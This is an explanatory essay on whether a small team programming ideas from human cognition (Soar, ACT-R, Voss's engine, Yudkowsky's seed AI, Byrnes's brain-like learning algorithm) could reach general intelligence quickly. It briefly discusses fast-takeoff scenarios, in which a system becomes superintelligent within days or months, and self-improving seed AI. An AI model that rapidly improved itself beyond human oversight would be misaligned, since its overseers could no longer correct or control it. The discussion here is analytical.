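# Could ideas from human cognition and conventional programming produce general intelligence quickly?

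## What the claim says and what would have to be true

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all the cognitive work a capable human can. The companies with the largest AI budgets pursue it by training neural networks, which are large webs of adjustable numbers, on enormous amounts of text and other data until useful behaviour appears. A smaller group of researchers thinks there is a faster way. They believe that the human mind rests on a modest set of principles, and that a team that knew those principles could write them as ordinary software, perhaps alongside a trained model, and have general intelligence fairly soon. Their opponents expect it to come from training at ever larger scale, or from slowly accumulating many separate parts.

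The machine-learning researcher Zhangir Azerbayev (2022) presented the disagreement as a dialogue between two imaginary advisers. Gottfried thinks that training neural networks has limits and that AGI needs a conceptual breakthrough about the nature of intelligence. Edmund thinks that scaling up large networks is the surest path, with breakthroughs playing only a minor role. Azerbayev traces their disagreement to one proposition, which he calls the legibility hypothesis. It holds that the human genome contains an algorithm for general intelligence that a person could deduce and reverse-engineer.

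The claim depends heavily on the word "legible". The genome is small, so whatever it specifies about the brain is in some sense short, but a short program can still be impossible for anyone to understand. The genome also specifies a newborn rather than an engineer, so even if Gottfried is right, the program his side recovers would be a learner that still had to be taught.

### Possible, soon, sudden

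People who defend the claim often treat three assertions as one: that ideas from human cognition plus conventional programming (software whose steps people write explicitly) can produce AGI at all, that a small team could do it within years, and that it would arrive suddenly. The assertions depend on different conditions, and each can be true without the next.

The claim that these ideas could produce general intelligence at all requires only that the principles are few enough to find, that somebody finds them, and that a computer can run them. None of these conditions implies a date. The essay *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* describes a "conceptual AGI" view, on which humanity first reaches AGI by combining significant ideas about intelligence, comparable to search, probability distributions or gradient descent (the rule for adjusting a network's numbers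 so that its errors shrink). On this view, many of the insights depend on earlier ones, so extra money and staff do little to speed up their discovery. The view does leave open that humanity already has all the ideas it needs. *Cognitive Emulation* (2023), a proposal from the AI company Conjecture, describes building systems that reason the way people do. Conjecture calls this method a slower path to AGI and recommends it because it expects it to be safer.

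A small team can finish within years only if the remaining work is mostly engineering that people can divide among themselves. In *The Secret is Out*, Peter Voss says this is true of his own company and that he sees no fundamental theoretical or technical issue left. He has 12 people, lists tasks for about 50 more, and expects to reach adult-level AGI in 18 to 24 months once he has them. That is roughly 90 to 125 person-years, which is tiny by the field's standards. If a fundamental issue does remain, adding 50 people will not be enough to meet that schedule.

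Voss's plan does not require general intelligence to arrive suddenly. He describes a system that advances through the stages of child development. He says it has reached roughly the language and reasoning level of three- and four-year-olds with less than ten person-years of work, and that the team is now extending it to the level of a five-year-old. The team would check each stage with its own benchmarks and with standard cognitive tests, and companies in various industries would use the system before any public release. If the plan worked, progress would be quick, but anyone with access to the test results could follow it.

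Researchers use "fast takeoff" to mean a passage from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI in months or less, with little warning. An older word for the extreme case is "foom". Steven Byrnes, in *Foom & Doom 1*, describes the typical scenario as a small team whose system goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or maybe months, on very little computing power. These two definitions have different starting points, so their durations can't be compared directly. Byrnes allows zero to two years, but he counts from when the new kind of AI still looks irrelevant, so the time from human level upward would be only part of that.

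Byrnes is also the clearest case of someone who expects AGI to arrive suddenly but not soon. He puts it "probably 5–25 years" away, without much confidence in the figure, but he is confident that little work will remain once someone finds the missing idea. A reader could therefore accept everything Byrnes writes about takeoff and still think Voss's timetable hopeless. An experiment in which a coded memory improved an AI system would be evidence about whether the combination can work, but it would provide little evidence about the timetable or the takeoff.

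### Written and trained behaviour

Leahy and Alfour (2024) remark in *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* that today's AIs are more "grown" than "written". To illustrate the difference, suppose a woman tells her software assistant on Monday that she has a dentist's appointment on Thursday at three. On Wednesday she asks it to push the dentist back a bit, into next week, but not to a day when she has the kids.

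Suppose first that the assistant consists entirely of explicit rules. A programmer has set up a table with a row for each appointment, listing its name, day, start time and length. One rule turns any sentence of the form "move X to Y" into a search for row X. Another checks whether Y overlaps with any other row, and a third either overwrites the row or returns an error message. The table keeps each appointment until someone deletes it, and if the program double-books someone, the programmer can find the faulty line and fix it. But the program can handle only the requests she anticipated. It has no rule for "push back a bit", or for "when I have the kids" unless she foresaw that customers would need a column for it.

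All of it could be replaced with a language model, a neural network that its developers have trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and usually trained further to follow instructions. Nobody wrote a rule for "push back a bit", but the training text contained many similar phrases, and training adjusted the model's numbers so that they produce a sensible reply, perhaps an offer of Tuesday afternoon. With no calendar attached, the appointment exists only in the text of the conversation. Once that text is gone, so is the appointment, because ordinary use does not change the model's numbers. The model also offers Tuesday without checking what else is happening that day. When the reply is wrong, there is no line of code to fix. The developers can train the model more and test it again, but Leahy and Alfour complain that fixing one test result this way often breaks others,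 with no way to predict which.

The remaining arrangement combines the two, and most AI assistants now on sale use it. Programmers surround the model with ordinary software, called a harness, that gives it memory, tools, a work loop and checks. The model converts the woman's loose request into a precise instruction to look up "dentist", and the calendar code returns the row for Thursday at three. The harness fetches a note, saved weeks ago in the memory store, that the children stay with her on Mondays and Tuesdays, and adds it to the model's input. The model proposes Wednesday at three, but the code finds a clash and rejects it. The model then proposes four o'clock, and the code writes the new row. People wrote the storage, the overlap check and the loop, while the model learned in training how to interpret "a bit" and connect a custody note to a dentist appointment.

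When this last assistant outperforms the bare model, the written parts account for some of the improvement. It is hard to judge how much, because the calendar code is useless here unless something else interprets the request. If the dentist's surgery has closed down and the woman needs a new dentist, the calendar code can't help, and any flexibility must come from the model or from further code that a programmer wrote in anticipation of such cases.

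Whether a system counts as written or trained also depends on which part of it one considers. The procedure that trains a language model is conventional software, and a fairly short piece of it, but people did not write the resulting behaviour. Voss's company had added many hand-crafted rules about language, logic and business to its engine for commercial customers, a compromise he calls the "Narrow AI Trap", but it removed them all for the AGI project. About half his team now designs lessons for the system. So even in the most optimistic small-team plan, people write the learning program, and the program learns most of what it can do. Hardly anyone in this dispute still proposes to write down by hand everything an adult knows.

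### What "ideas from human cognition" can mean

The phrase covers at least three kinds of thing, and an argument that succeeds for one of them can fail for another.

Psychology supplies lists of mental faculties. A typical one, from an article in The Conversation, includes perception and action, short-term memory for what matters in the present situation, long-term memories for skills and knowledge, reasoning and decision making, emotion and motivation, and learning. Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, proposed in 1990 that researchers should stop studying such faculties one at a time and build unified theories of the whole. Programs that implement such theories are called cognitive architectures. Each has a fixed design of memories, processes and control that it uses for every task. Voss's chapter *Essentials of general intelligence*, in the same tradition, proposes a limited number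 of distinct but tightly integrated components, which he considers existing hardware and software good enough to build. Engineers can start building from a list like this right away, but the name of a faculty describes a job and leaves open how to do it. "Long-term memory" could mean the appointment table or whatever lets the woman recall, unprompted, that her last dentist was rough.

Another idea is the brain's learning algorithm, the procedure by which the brain changes itself from experience, as distinct from what it has learned. Byrnes regards the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, as more or less one such procedure repeated everywhere, starting from random settings. In the office, it would correspond to whatever allows a new secretary to pick up any firm's scheduling habits in a fortnight. The algorithm would be far more valuable than a list of faculties, since the faculties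 might follow from it. But nobody has it, as Byrnes acknowledges when he says that dozens of theories explain what the layers of the cortex do and that they disagree with one another.

Ideas from human cognition also include the reasoning steps that people can report. Leahy and Alfour define a cognitive program as anything one could write on a sheet of paper, hand to an intern and expect the intern to do reasonably well. An example is "Check her calendar, rule out the days with the children, ring the surgery, confirm by email." Conjecture wants systems that are good at chess for the same reasons humans are. It accepts either neural networks or traditional code for each step, as long as the step does what a person's thinking would do there and contains nothing else hidden. Reported steps are easy to write down and inspect, but they leave out a lot, including the education and common sense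 the intern already has. Conjecture also concedes that much human intuition remains as poorly understood as the inside of a neural network.

The claim sounds strongest when its defenders switch between these meanings. A project based on faculties and reportable steps looks quick because those ideas are available now. The learning algorithm would look sufficient for general intelligence, but no one has it. No one has yet shown an idea that is both available and sufficient, and defenders of the claim should say which meaning they intend.

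### Where to set the bar

IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* reports that academics don't agree on what would qualify as AGI. The choice of definition changes the answer more than one might expect.

The definition at the head of this section is about performance, and a system meets it by doing nearly all the cognitive work that a capable human does. Many specialised systems working together could meet it, and so could a language model inside an elaborate harness, however much hand-written code that took. People would probably see this kind of AGI coming, because AI would become able to do one kind of work after another.

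Voss instead sets a bar for learning. His target is a system that runs on a single off-the-shelf computer and can learn by itself any cognitive task that a smart, educated remote worker could learn, with no more training material, help or time than the worker would need. A machine might pass with only a child's knowledge if it could learn the rest by studying, but the ability to do ten thousand office jobs would not be enough if it could not learn the next one unaided. This definition makes the goal more achievable for a small team, which needs to build only the learner. It also makes a sudden advance more plausible, because a system that can learn any job will not stay limited to a few for long.

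Byrnes's standard for AGI requires autonomy on a large scale. His example of what existing AIs cannot do is to write a business plan, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars of revenue a year with no human intervention. Taken literally, this standard excludes nearly every individual human, though he has in mind groups of people as much as individuals. It explains why he holds that AGI does not exist and that its method is still undiscovered, even though existing systems do a great deal of paid intellectual work. Someone using the performance definition might conclude from the same systems that the matter is nearly settled in favour of training.

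### Who holds what

Voss would program a mind directly. So would the builders of Soar, a cognitive architecture that Newell helped start. Eliezer Yudkowsky once proposed doing this with a seed AI, a first system able to understand and improve its own program. They all look for general intelligence in the design of the whole system, which must have the right memories, processes and control, with the right way of learning built in.

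Byrnes expects AGI to come from the brain's learning algorithm, once somebody works it out. He would rather nobody worked it out until there is a good plan for making the resulting AGI safe.

Others would keep the language model and write code around it to add human-like faculties, especially memory and planning. Conjecture's cognitive emulation is a similar but more cautious idea. The optimists in this group think current models are closer to human-like cognition than they appear, and that adding a few neglected faculties would close much of the gap.

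On the opposing side, the computer scientist Richard Sutton holds that general methods that exploit growing computing power eventually outperform methods built on what researchers know about thinking. The economist Robin Hanson expects progress to come from the slow accumulation of a great many parts. They disagree about whether a simple method underlies intelligence, but on either view a small team with a theory of the mind is unlikely to succeed.

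## The case for programming a mind directly

The argument for writing a mind as software starts from the idea that thinking consists of manipulating symbols, which Newell and Simon proposed in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, their 1975 Turing Award lecture. Computers also manipulate symbols, so if Newell and Simon were right, a program can be a mind, and the remaining task is to find the right program.

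### Thought as symbol manipulation

Their definition of a physical symbol system is broad. Such a system has symbols, which can be any physical patterns, and expressions, which are arrangements of symbols. It also has processes that create, change, copy and destroy expressions. An expression designates something if it lets the system affect that thing or behave in a way that depends on it. In a calendar program, the row for Thursday at three designates a dentist's appointment, because the program can use it to sound a reminder or reject a conflicting booking. Some expressions designate processes, and the system interprets such an expression by carrying out the process. A computer does this whenever it runs a stored program.

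Newell and Simon's physical symbol system hypothesis is that a physical symbol system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". They mean that anything with general intelligence, people included, will prove on analysis to be a symbol system, and that any large enough symbol system can be organised to show general intelligence. They define general intelligent action as having the same scope as human action, so that in any real situation the system's behaviour suits its ends and the demands of its surroundings, within some limits of speed and complexity.

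They treated this as an empirical claim that could be false and offered evidence for each half. Their evidence for sufficiency was twenty years of programs that solved puzzles, scheduled work and interpreted scenes. In ten or fifteen years, chess programs had gone from merely making legal moves to competing with serious amateurs. Their evidence for necessity came from psychology. Researchers recorded people thinking aloud while working on problems, then wrote programs that went through similar steps. Such recordings were the source of many of the basic mechanisms of the General Problem Solver, an early program that separated problem-solving methods from knowledge of any one subject.

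Newell and Simon also counted the absence of rival theories as evidence for their hypothesis. The alternatives of the day, behaviourism and Gestalt psychology, were too vague for anyone to turn into a program that did anything difficult. That argument no longer holds, because trained neural networks are a specific alternative and do difficult things. A defender can answer that a computer running a neural network is still a symbol system, since Newell and Simon themselves said that general-purpose computers closely resemble the systems they define. That answer saves the hypothesis, but a hypothesis that counts trained networks as symbol systems gives no reason to program a mind instead of training one.

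Programming a mind directly therefore also requires that people can find the right organisation and write it down in symbols they understand. Newell and Simon contributed the idea of heuristic search. On their account, stating a problem means supplying a test for solutions and a way of generating candidates. Anyone can test for checkmate, but nobody has a generator that produces only winning moves, so a player has to try alternatives and judge them by rough measures. Intelligence in a system with limited resources consists of choosing well what to try next. They admitted that working out what the alternatives are in an unfamiliar situation was still at the frontier of research.

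### One decision in Soar

Soar implements this picture as a fixed architecture. The *Introduction* to its manual states the goal of supporting the full range of tasks expected of an intelligent agent, from the routine to the open-ended. In *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, Laird (2022) gives Soar's central hypothesis that the human mind has enough regularity above the level of neurons for a program to capture what it does without simulating neurons.

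In a variation on one of Laird's examples, a robot stands in a hallway with the goal of reaching the kitchen. One door leads to an office and another to a dining room, which opens onto the kitchen.

At the start of each cycle, Soar puts data from the robot's sensors into working memory. Working memory holds the current situation as three-part statements, each with an object, an attribute and a value, such as "robot, location, hallway" or "dining room, opens onto, kitchen". It also holds the goal.

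Soar then compares the conditions of its rules with working memory and carries out the actions of all the matching rules in parallel. A rule about doorways matches twice, so it proposes two operators (Soar's term for possible actions), one to go to the office and one to go to the dining room. Other rules can add preferences, for example that one operator is better than another or that Soar should reject one. If somebody shuts the office door, the conditions for proposing the office operator no longer hold, so Soar withdraws the proposal.

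Once no more rules fire, a fixed procedure reads the preferences. If they single out one operator, Soar selects it. Further rules then carry it out by issuing a motor command, and the next cycle begins. Laird estimates that real-time behaviour requires a cycle time of around 50 milliseconds, which Soar achieves even with millions of items in long-term memory. Because separate rules propose, evaluate and carry out an action, a programmer can add a new reason for avoiding the action without changing the other rules.

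In the hallway, however, no rule creates a preference between the doors, so Soar reaches an impasse. Impasses also arise when no rule proposes anything, or when Soar has selected an operator such as "fetch the cup" and no rule carries it out directly. In each case Soar creates a substate, a new workspace linked to the original situation, where the subgoal is to supply whatever is missing. Soar runs the same cycle of matching and choosing there. The robot's rules simulate each move in turn, which shows that the dining room is next to the kitchen and the office leads nowhere useful. The rules then add a preference for the dining room to the original state, which breaks the tie, and Soar deletes the substate.

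Soar also keeps the result, by a process called chunking. It traces the new preference back through the rules that produced it and collects every fact in the original state that the preference depended on. Those facts become the conditions of a new rule, and the preference becomes its action. Soar generalises over the particular rooms, so the rule might read: if the goal is to reach a room, and a proposed move leads to a place that opens onto that room, prefer that move. The next time, the robot takes the right door without stopping to plan, even in a different building.

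This mechanism is elegant and probably the best argument for the approach. One procedure detects a gap in knowledge, fills it by deliberate reasoning and turns the answer into habit, much as a learner driver's careful checks become automatic. The approach has also worked outside toy problems. TacAir-Soar, an agent with more than 8,000 rules, flew all the US tactical air missions for fixed-wing aircraft in simulation, and could change missions in flight while communicating in standard military language.

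But chunking can only compile reasoning that Soar could do in the substate. The robot learned to choose the dining room because it already had a map and rules for simulating a move. Laird adds that chunking requires reasoning that would give the same result every time, so Soar does not use it where a decision depends on numeric preferences, which Soar adjusts through reward.

### How ACT-R remembers

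Soar's method of retrieving facts comes from ACT-R, the other old and widely used architecture in this tradition. ACT-R's developers put more emphasis on modelling human behaviour and the brain. *A Novel Skill Modeling Approach* (2025) describes ACT-R as having a symbolic level, which contains facts and rules, and a subsymbolic level of quantities that determine which facts and rules are used.

Soar places no limit on the contents of working memory, as *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022) points out. ACT-R is much stricter. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026), a review of both systems and their successors, describes a small working state in ACT-R made up of buffers for the goal, for retrieval, for perception and for movement. Everything else has to come from long-term memory, and each fact there has an activation that determines whether ACT-R can retrieve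 it and how long retrieval takes. The part of activation that reflects past use, called base-level activation, is

B = ln(t₁^(−d) + t₂^(−d) + … + tₙ^(−d))

where each t is the time since one of the occasions on which the fact was in use, and d is a rate of decay, usually 0.5.

Suppose someone used a door code 10 seconds ago and also 100 seconds ago. With d at 0.5, each use contributes one divided by the square root of its age, which gives 0.316 and 0.1. These add up to 0.416, and B, the natural logarithm of that sum, is about −0.88. B matters only in comparison with a threshold and with the activation of competing memories, so the negative sign has no special meaning. After another 100 seconds without use, the ages are 110 and 200 seconds, the sum is 0.166 and B is about −1.80. In ACT-R's standard equations, retrieval time is inversely proportional to the sum, other things being equal, so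 the code now takes two and a half times as long to recall, if it can be recalled at all.

The equation correctly predicts that people forget fast at first and then ever more slowly, and that a fact they have used many times stays available much longer than one they used once. But in this simple form it fails to predict that people usually remember better in the long run after spaced practice. Suppose two people last saw a word 100 seconds ago, and one had also seen it 10 seconds before that, the other 900 seconds before. The equation gives the first person the stronger memory (−1.63 against −2.03), and continues to do so however much time passes. To fix this, later versions of ACT-R's memory equation let the decay rate vary.

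Activation also spreads between linked facts. In Laird's example, the concept of a river raises the activation of the riverside sense of "bank" for someone in a canoe. A Soar model that combined this mechanism with a large stock of word associations attempted the Remote Associates Test, in which a person has to find a word that goes with three others, such as "cheese" for "swiss", "cake" and "cottage". How difficult the problems were for the model closely matched how difficult they were for people, with an R² of 0.98. This is good evidence that the theory captures something about human recall, but much weaker evidence that a program with such a memory would be generally intelligent, because the test supplies the cue words, while in ordinary life a person has to work out what to look for.

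### Yudkowsky's layers and a sense for code

Yudkowsky wanted to program a mind too, but he thought most attempts represented thought far too simply. His online document *General Intelligence and Seed AI* set out an early design, and *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) developed the theory behind it. He divides a mind into five levels, each built on the one below. Code is at the bottom. Above it are sensory modalities, which pick out features in sense data and can also run in reverse to create mental images. Concepts come next, then thoughts, which combine concepts, and finally deliberation, the train of thought that people notice as an inner voice.

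To show why the lower levels matter, Yudkowsky asks the reader to picture a triangular light bulb. Most people can do it in under a second. He saw a pyramid with smooth edges and a base like an ordinary bulb's. To form that image, his mind had to select shape as the relevant part of "triangular", turn a flat figure into a solid one, and round off the edges, perhaps because sharp glass is dangerous. A program in which "light bulb" is only a label linked to other labels cannot do any of this. He says the most debilitating error in AI is building a high-level process without the levels beneath it.

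The design was for a seed AI, and its intended advantage over human programmers was a sensory modality for code. People see the edge of a table without reasoning about it, but they have no such sense for assembly language, the elementary instructions that a processor carries out. They have to work through programs by abstract reasoning, with help from compilers, and the fragility of software shows how awkwardly they do it. An AI with feature detectors for code might notice a faulty loop without such reasoning. Yudkowsky thought such a system might surpass human programmers while its general intelligence was still fairly primitive. It would never get bored, and at first it would improve small parts of itself against simple measures that its programmers supplied.

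Language models have since learned to write programs from examples, without anyone designing a sense for code, so a hand-built one is evidently not a requirement for competent programming. Yudkowsky also warned that self-improvement would be no way around the original problem, because it yields nothing until the system already has some general intelligence to apply. (What might follow after that point belongs to the question of takeoff.)

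His theory is hard to reconcile with the hope that a small set of principles will be enough. He calls the search for one simple process behind intelligence "physics envy", and compares a mind to a body that stops working without its heart. He writes that the problem in AI is always harder and deeper than it looks. But he thinks foresight gives the small team an advantage over evolution. Evolution can only keep changes that help immediately, while a designer can introduce several parts at once that are useless on their own.

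Yudkowsky later withdrew much of this as a guide to building AI. In *Re: strong and weakly self improving processes*, a mailing list message, Yudkowsky (2006) said that many of his opinions had changed, though he still considered the paper a decent hypothesis about the evolutionary psychology of human general intelligence. In his essay *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he recalls that in 2002 he thought he was writing about AI and opposing human-like designs, when in fact he was still looking to the human brain for inspiration. His criticisms of thin symbols can still hold, but he stopped treating the five levels as a blueprint.

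### A few parts, tightly joined

Yudkowsky's paper and Voss's *Essentials of general intelligence* were chapters for the book that became *Artificial General Intelligence*, which Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin edited. Voss was much more optimistic than Yudkowsky about the amount of work involved.

Voss lists only a few foundational abilities: the system must remember and recognise patterns, relate them to one another, learn actions, use feedback from its goals, and adjust its own settings. All of these operate on a single network that reorganises itself as it learns. In *Essentials of general intelligence*, Voss describes his contribution as a particular selection and integration of existing techniques, rather than a single brilliant invention. He also holds that abstract thought, language and logic need no foundations beyond these abilities. He argues that relatively little genetic change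 and evolutionary time separate humans from higher animals, so most of the hard work is over once a machine can form concepts as well as a young child or an ape. He sees no need to copy the brain, since engineers built aircraft without reverse-engineering birds.

The prototype ran on a single PC with a 2 GHz processor and 512 megabytes of memory, and could process several complex patterns a second against more than a million stored features. Voss planned to try it as a security monitor, as an assistant that names objects in a scene, and as an explorer of a virtual maze. Other programs had already done these things, but he wanted one engine to do them all without task-specific programming. That would have been a real sign of generality, but the chapter reports no scores. Although Voss was confident in existing hardware, he expected that scaling the system up to human-level storage and processing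 would take very substantial resources.

The step from animal to human is the weakest part of his argument. A small genetic difference shows that evolution had little left to change, but not that engineers will find the change easy to identify. It also does not help with reaching the animal's level first.

Goertzel gives a more developed account of what the parts must do for one another. He argues that each method of reasoning gets stuck in its own way. A logic engine searching for a proof soon faces more possible next steps than it can examine, and a program that evolves solutions by trial and error can spend all its time on useless variants. In OpenCog, his open-source system, these methods share one large network of facts, goals and procedures, so each can use the others' partial results. When the logic engine gets stuck, a process that tracks which items have recently proved useful can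 narrow its options, or the evolutionary process can supply a pattern for it to check. Goertzel calls this cognitive synergy. Hyperon, a redesign of OpenCog, goes further by storing programs in the same network, where other programs can inspect and rewrite them.

The idea resembles Soar's impasse, except that help comes from a different kind of algorithm rather than another round of the same cycle. It addresses a real weakness, because a method that fails alone may need only a small hint to succeed. It also makes the project very hard to judge from outside. If the benefit appears only when all the parts work together, a disappointing half-built system is weak evidence about the finished one, and its builders can always attribute a failure to whatever is still missing.

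Voss had a different complaint about Novamente, Goertzel's project at the time. In a section he wrote with Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, he conceded that its internal states were relatively easy to understand. But he objected that its high-level reasoning depended on meanings that a designer had coded by hand and that were not based on the system's own interaction with the world, so he expected it to run into the old problems of symbolic AI.

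### Where the knowledge comes from

Critics of hand-programmed minds often begin with those old problems, above all the enormous number of things adults know but would never think to write down. This is a powerful objection to entering knowledge by hand, as the Cyc project did, but Voss and Yudkowsky make it themselves. Voss says that a store of facts has no mechanism for acquiring more, and he doubts that facts about cats and dogs mean much to a computer that has never encountered an animal.

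Yudkowsky argues by analogy with arithmetic. He imagines researchers who do not know how a processor adds and try to build an "expert system" for addition by recording individual sums, such as 2 + 2 = 4 and 21 + 16 = 37. For 32-bit numbers, they would need about eighteen billion billion entries. They would complain of a common-sense problem for addition and launch internet projects to collect more sums, when all they lacked was a short, lower-level procedure for adding. He grants that the analogy is unfair in places and does not prove that AI's troubles have the same cause. But it explains how someone could take the failure of hand-entered knowledge as a reason to look for better mechanisms without losing faith in programming.

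The reply succeeds only if the resulting programs learn, and Soar offers the best-documented test. Rosie, a Soar agent that takes instruction in restricted English, has learned more than 60 games and puzzles, including their goals, legal moves and special vocabulary. It can generalise from a single lesson rather than needing thousands of examples. But Rosie starts with a good deal of language and task knowledge, and Laird says that agents without it do not learn new tasks from scratch. Soar also does not automatically add to its memory for facts, so an agent has to store each one deliberately unless its developers load an existing database.

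Some researchers now fill the gap with a language model. In *CogRec* (2025), a system for recommending products and other items, Soar passes an impasse to a language model when its own rules cannot settle it, and chunking turns the model's advice into a permanent rule. *NL2GenSym* (2025) uses language models to generate Soar rules from descriptions in ordinary language. Laird also co-wrote a 2022 paper on prompting language models to support task learning. These combinations are sensible, but a trained network now supplies the knowledge, so their successes are weak evidence for programming a mind directly. They also risk making mistakes permanent, because chunking produces rules that are correct only relative to the reasoning in the substate, and that reasoning may rest on bad advice.

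### Brittleness and perception

Voss defines brittleness as the inability to adapt to changing requirements or to cope with data outside a predefined range. He proposes approximate matching as a remedy, so that the system can relate an unfamiliar input to something similar it has learned.

Soar handles missing knowledge through impasses, which are a better remedy than critics usually acknowledge. Where many programs would stop or choose at random, Soar detects that it lacks knowledge and creates a substate in which to reason about the gap. But this reasoning also requires knowledge. Laird notes that some rules must respond to the impasse by proposing what to do about it, and that without them the substate reaches an impasse too. Also, no impasse occurs when a single rule matches but is wrong. For example, if the robot's map shows a door that the owners have since bricked up, Soar will still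 choose to go through it.

Proponents of this approach disagree about perception. Yudkowsky argues that much of thinking relies on imagery, so a mind without senses would lack the material for its concepts. Voss agrees that concepts need a basis in experience, but he wants to start with radically reduced senses and cites Helen Keller and Stephen Hawking as proof that full senses and movement are inessential. Their cases show that intelligence can survive great sensory or physical loss, but not that it can develop in a machine with only a few simple inputs. Keller had touch, Hawking lost movement only as an adult, and both had human brains that evolution had shaped for rich perception.

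Soar handles perception with a separate spatial-visual system, which can rotate an imagined object, simulate a vehicle's path or keep track of a block hidden by a robot's arm. Other code first has to identify the objects. Soar then extracts symbolic statements about them, such as "the block is to the left of the cup". It has no built-in ability to learn new perceptual categories, so a robot running Soar depends on another system to identify unfamiliar kinds of objects.

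Laird himself rates Soar on fifteen capabilities, several of them from a list by Newell, and gives it eight "yes", five "partial" and two "no" grades. The "yes" grades include real-time action, planning and the use of many kinds of knowledge. Language and learning from experience are among the "partial" grades, and the two "no" grades are for a sense of self and common-sense knowledge. He remarks that an optimist would call this well past halfway, but after forty years of work he feels that essential elements are still missing. He also suspects that the grades are generous, because a "yes" often means only that some agents have shown a capability on some tasks.

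Laird thinks Soar's biggest gap is that an agent cannot "bootstrap" itself from the architecture and some innate knowledge to become capable across many tasks. Rosie does not get far without a person closely guiding it, and it cannot form new abstract concepts by itself. Laird does not know whether the lack of common sense comes from missing knowledge or a fault in the architecture. The difference matters a great deal to a small team, because the team could teach the system the knowledge it lacks but would have to discover a missing mechanism.

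Soar casts doubt on Voss's claim that a few well-integrated components are enough. It has separate memories for skills, facts and experiences, several ways of learning, and a single decision process that ties them together, yet it has not produced general intelligence. Voss could reply that Soar has the wrong components, since it works mainly with symbols where he would use patterns learned through the senses. He may be right, but that would mean the hard part is choosing the components rather than integrating them, and researchers have not yet agreed on which ones to use.

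## The case for copying the brain's learning algorithm

Soar's builders chose its memories and processes themselves. Someone who doubts that people can choose such parts correctly could instead write the brain's learning algorithm as software and let the software learn the rest. The program might be short, since nobody would have to write down what the system knows about the world. Byrnes develops this position in detail.

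### Which parts of the brain learn

In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, the second part of his series *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety* (last revised in January 2026), Byrnes divides the brain according to whether a region is useful to the animal before it has learned anything. A region "learns from scratch" if its first outputs help the animal no more often than chance would. A randomly initialized neural network and a blank flash drive both fit this definition.

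He thinks more than 90% of the human brain by volume belongs in this class. The cortex (which he defines to include the hippocampus) and the striatum beneath it make up about 80%, and the cerebellum adds another 10%. The main exceptions are the hypothalamus and the brainstem, which work from birth. Mice, for example, have a brainstem circuit that detects an approaching bird and connects directly to another that makes them run. These innate regions can change with experience, but only in small, prearranged ways. One connection in the mouse hypothalamus in effect counts the fights the animal has won and makes it more aggressive as the count rises.

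Learning from scratch still depends heavily on genes. In Byrnes's account, they specify the rules for changing connections and producing output, the large-scale wiring diagram, and settings such as how fast each area learns.

Byrnes's evidence varies in quality. If the cortex is useless at birth, anything useful that a newborn does must come from elsewhere in the brain. He cites developmental researchers who hold that the cortex gains control of the eyes, face and limbs gradually, over the first year and beyond. But experiments on infants are hard to interpret. Psychologists have argued for decades over whether newborns copy an adult who sticks out his tongue, because newborns also stick out their tongues in response to flashing lights and bursts of music. Older infants may have learned the abilities they show in experiments, since a three-month-old has already been awake for about four million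 seconds.

Byrnes also points to the brain's granule cells, tiny neurons that seem to mix incoming signals in random combinations. If the mixing is random, the regions that receive the result must learn what it means before they can use it. Genetically identical fruit flies differ in the corresponding wiring, but Byrnes isn't sure the same is true of vertebrates. He says he is confident mostly because he has assumed the hypothesis for years and it keeps yielding satisfying explanations. This is weak evidence, because a flexible framework can yield satisfying explanations even if it is false.

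Evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker believe that the cortex contains innate modules, and other researchers say that evolution "pretrained" it. Byrnes disagrees, but if they are right, a copied learning algorithm would start without knowledge that every human baby has, and someone would have to recover that knowledge too.

### One decision

In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to be a kind of "actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning". Reinforcement learning means learning from reward and penalty. It is model-based if the system predicts what an action would lead to before taking it. A part called the actor proposes actions, and a part called the critic estimates how well they will turn out.

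One of his examples, a queue for ice cream, can show how the regions might work together. A hungry woman sees a man called Ahmed standing in the queue. Her cortex, which constantly predicts sights and sounds, learns that he gets an ice cream after a few minutes and that nobody minds. This knowledge alone gives her no reason to act.

Then she thinks of joining the queue. Her cortex fills in the consequences: a few minutes of standing, then ice cream. Circuits in the striatum, trained by past experience, turn this imagined outcome into a forecast of reward. The forecast goes to the hypothalamus and brainstem, where evolution has built circuits that rate eating when hungry as good and pain as bad. If the result is favourable, the thought persists and leads to movement; otherwise it fades and another replaces it. When she finally eats, the innate circuits produce an actual reward, and the striatum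 adjusts its forecast for next time.

The brain's innate regions, such as the hypothalamus, determine what counts as good, and the learned regions work out how to get it. Byrnes describes a hypothetical bird whose brainstem can judge a good song but contains no instructions for singing one, so the bird has to learn how by trial and error. A programmer copying this arrangement would have to write both the learning algorithm and the reward function, the code that scores outcomes. Byrnes researches the reward function because nobody yet knows how to write one that would make such an AI intrinsically kind.

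### Why he thinks language models lack it

Language models also start from random numbers, and Byrnes regards brain-like AGI as a branch of machine learning. For him, the important difference between language models and brains is how learning leads to action. When the next letter in a training text is "a", training makes the model more likely to output "a" in that context, so an observation turns directly into behaviour. This can't happen in a person, whose observations are sights and sounds and whose actions are commands to muscles. People do imitate one another, but only when they want to. For example, someone might take up skateboarding because a friend they admire does it, but avoid it if someone they despise does it.

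In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes attributes 99% of a language model's competence to imitation. He illustrates this with made-up odds of producing a difficult proof, which are 1 in 10⁵⁰ before any training, 0.1% after training on text, 1% after training on ratings of its answers, and 30% after a final stage that rewards verifiably correct answers. The odds improve by about 49.5 factors of ten in total, and training on text accounts for 47 of them, or 95%. But the remaining 2.5 turn a model that almost never finds the proof into one that often does. Readers of his 2026 post *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* similarly objected that some of the information a model absorbs matters far more than the rest. Byrnes agrees that the final stage makes models much better at what companies want, but he considers it a small change to the model as a whole.

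In the discussion of *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), Byrnes imagines a language model trained on text without any linear algebra (the mathematics of matrices) or anything that depends on it. The model then receives linear algebra textbooks in its input. Byrnes predicts that it could not answer hard questions that go beyond the books.

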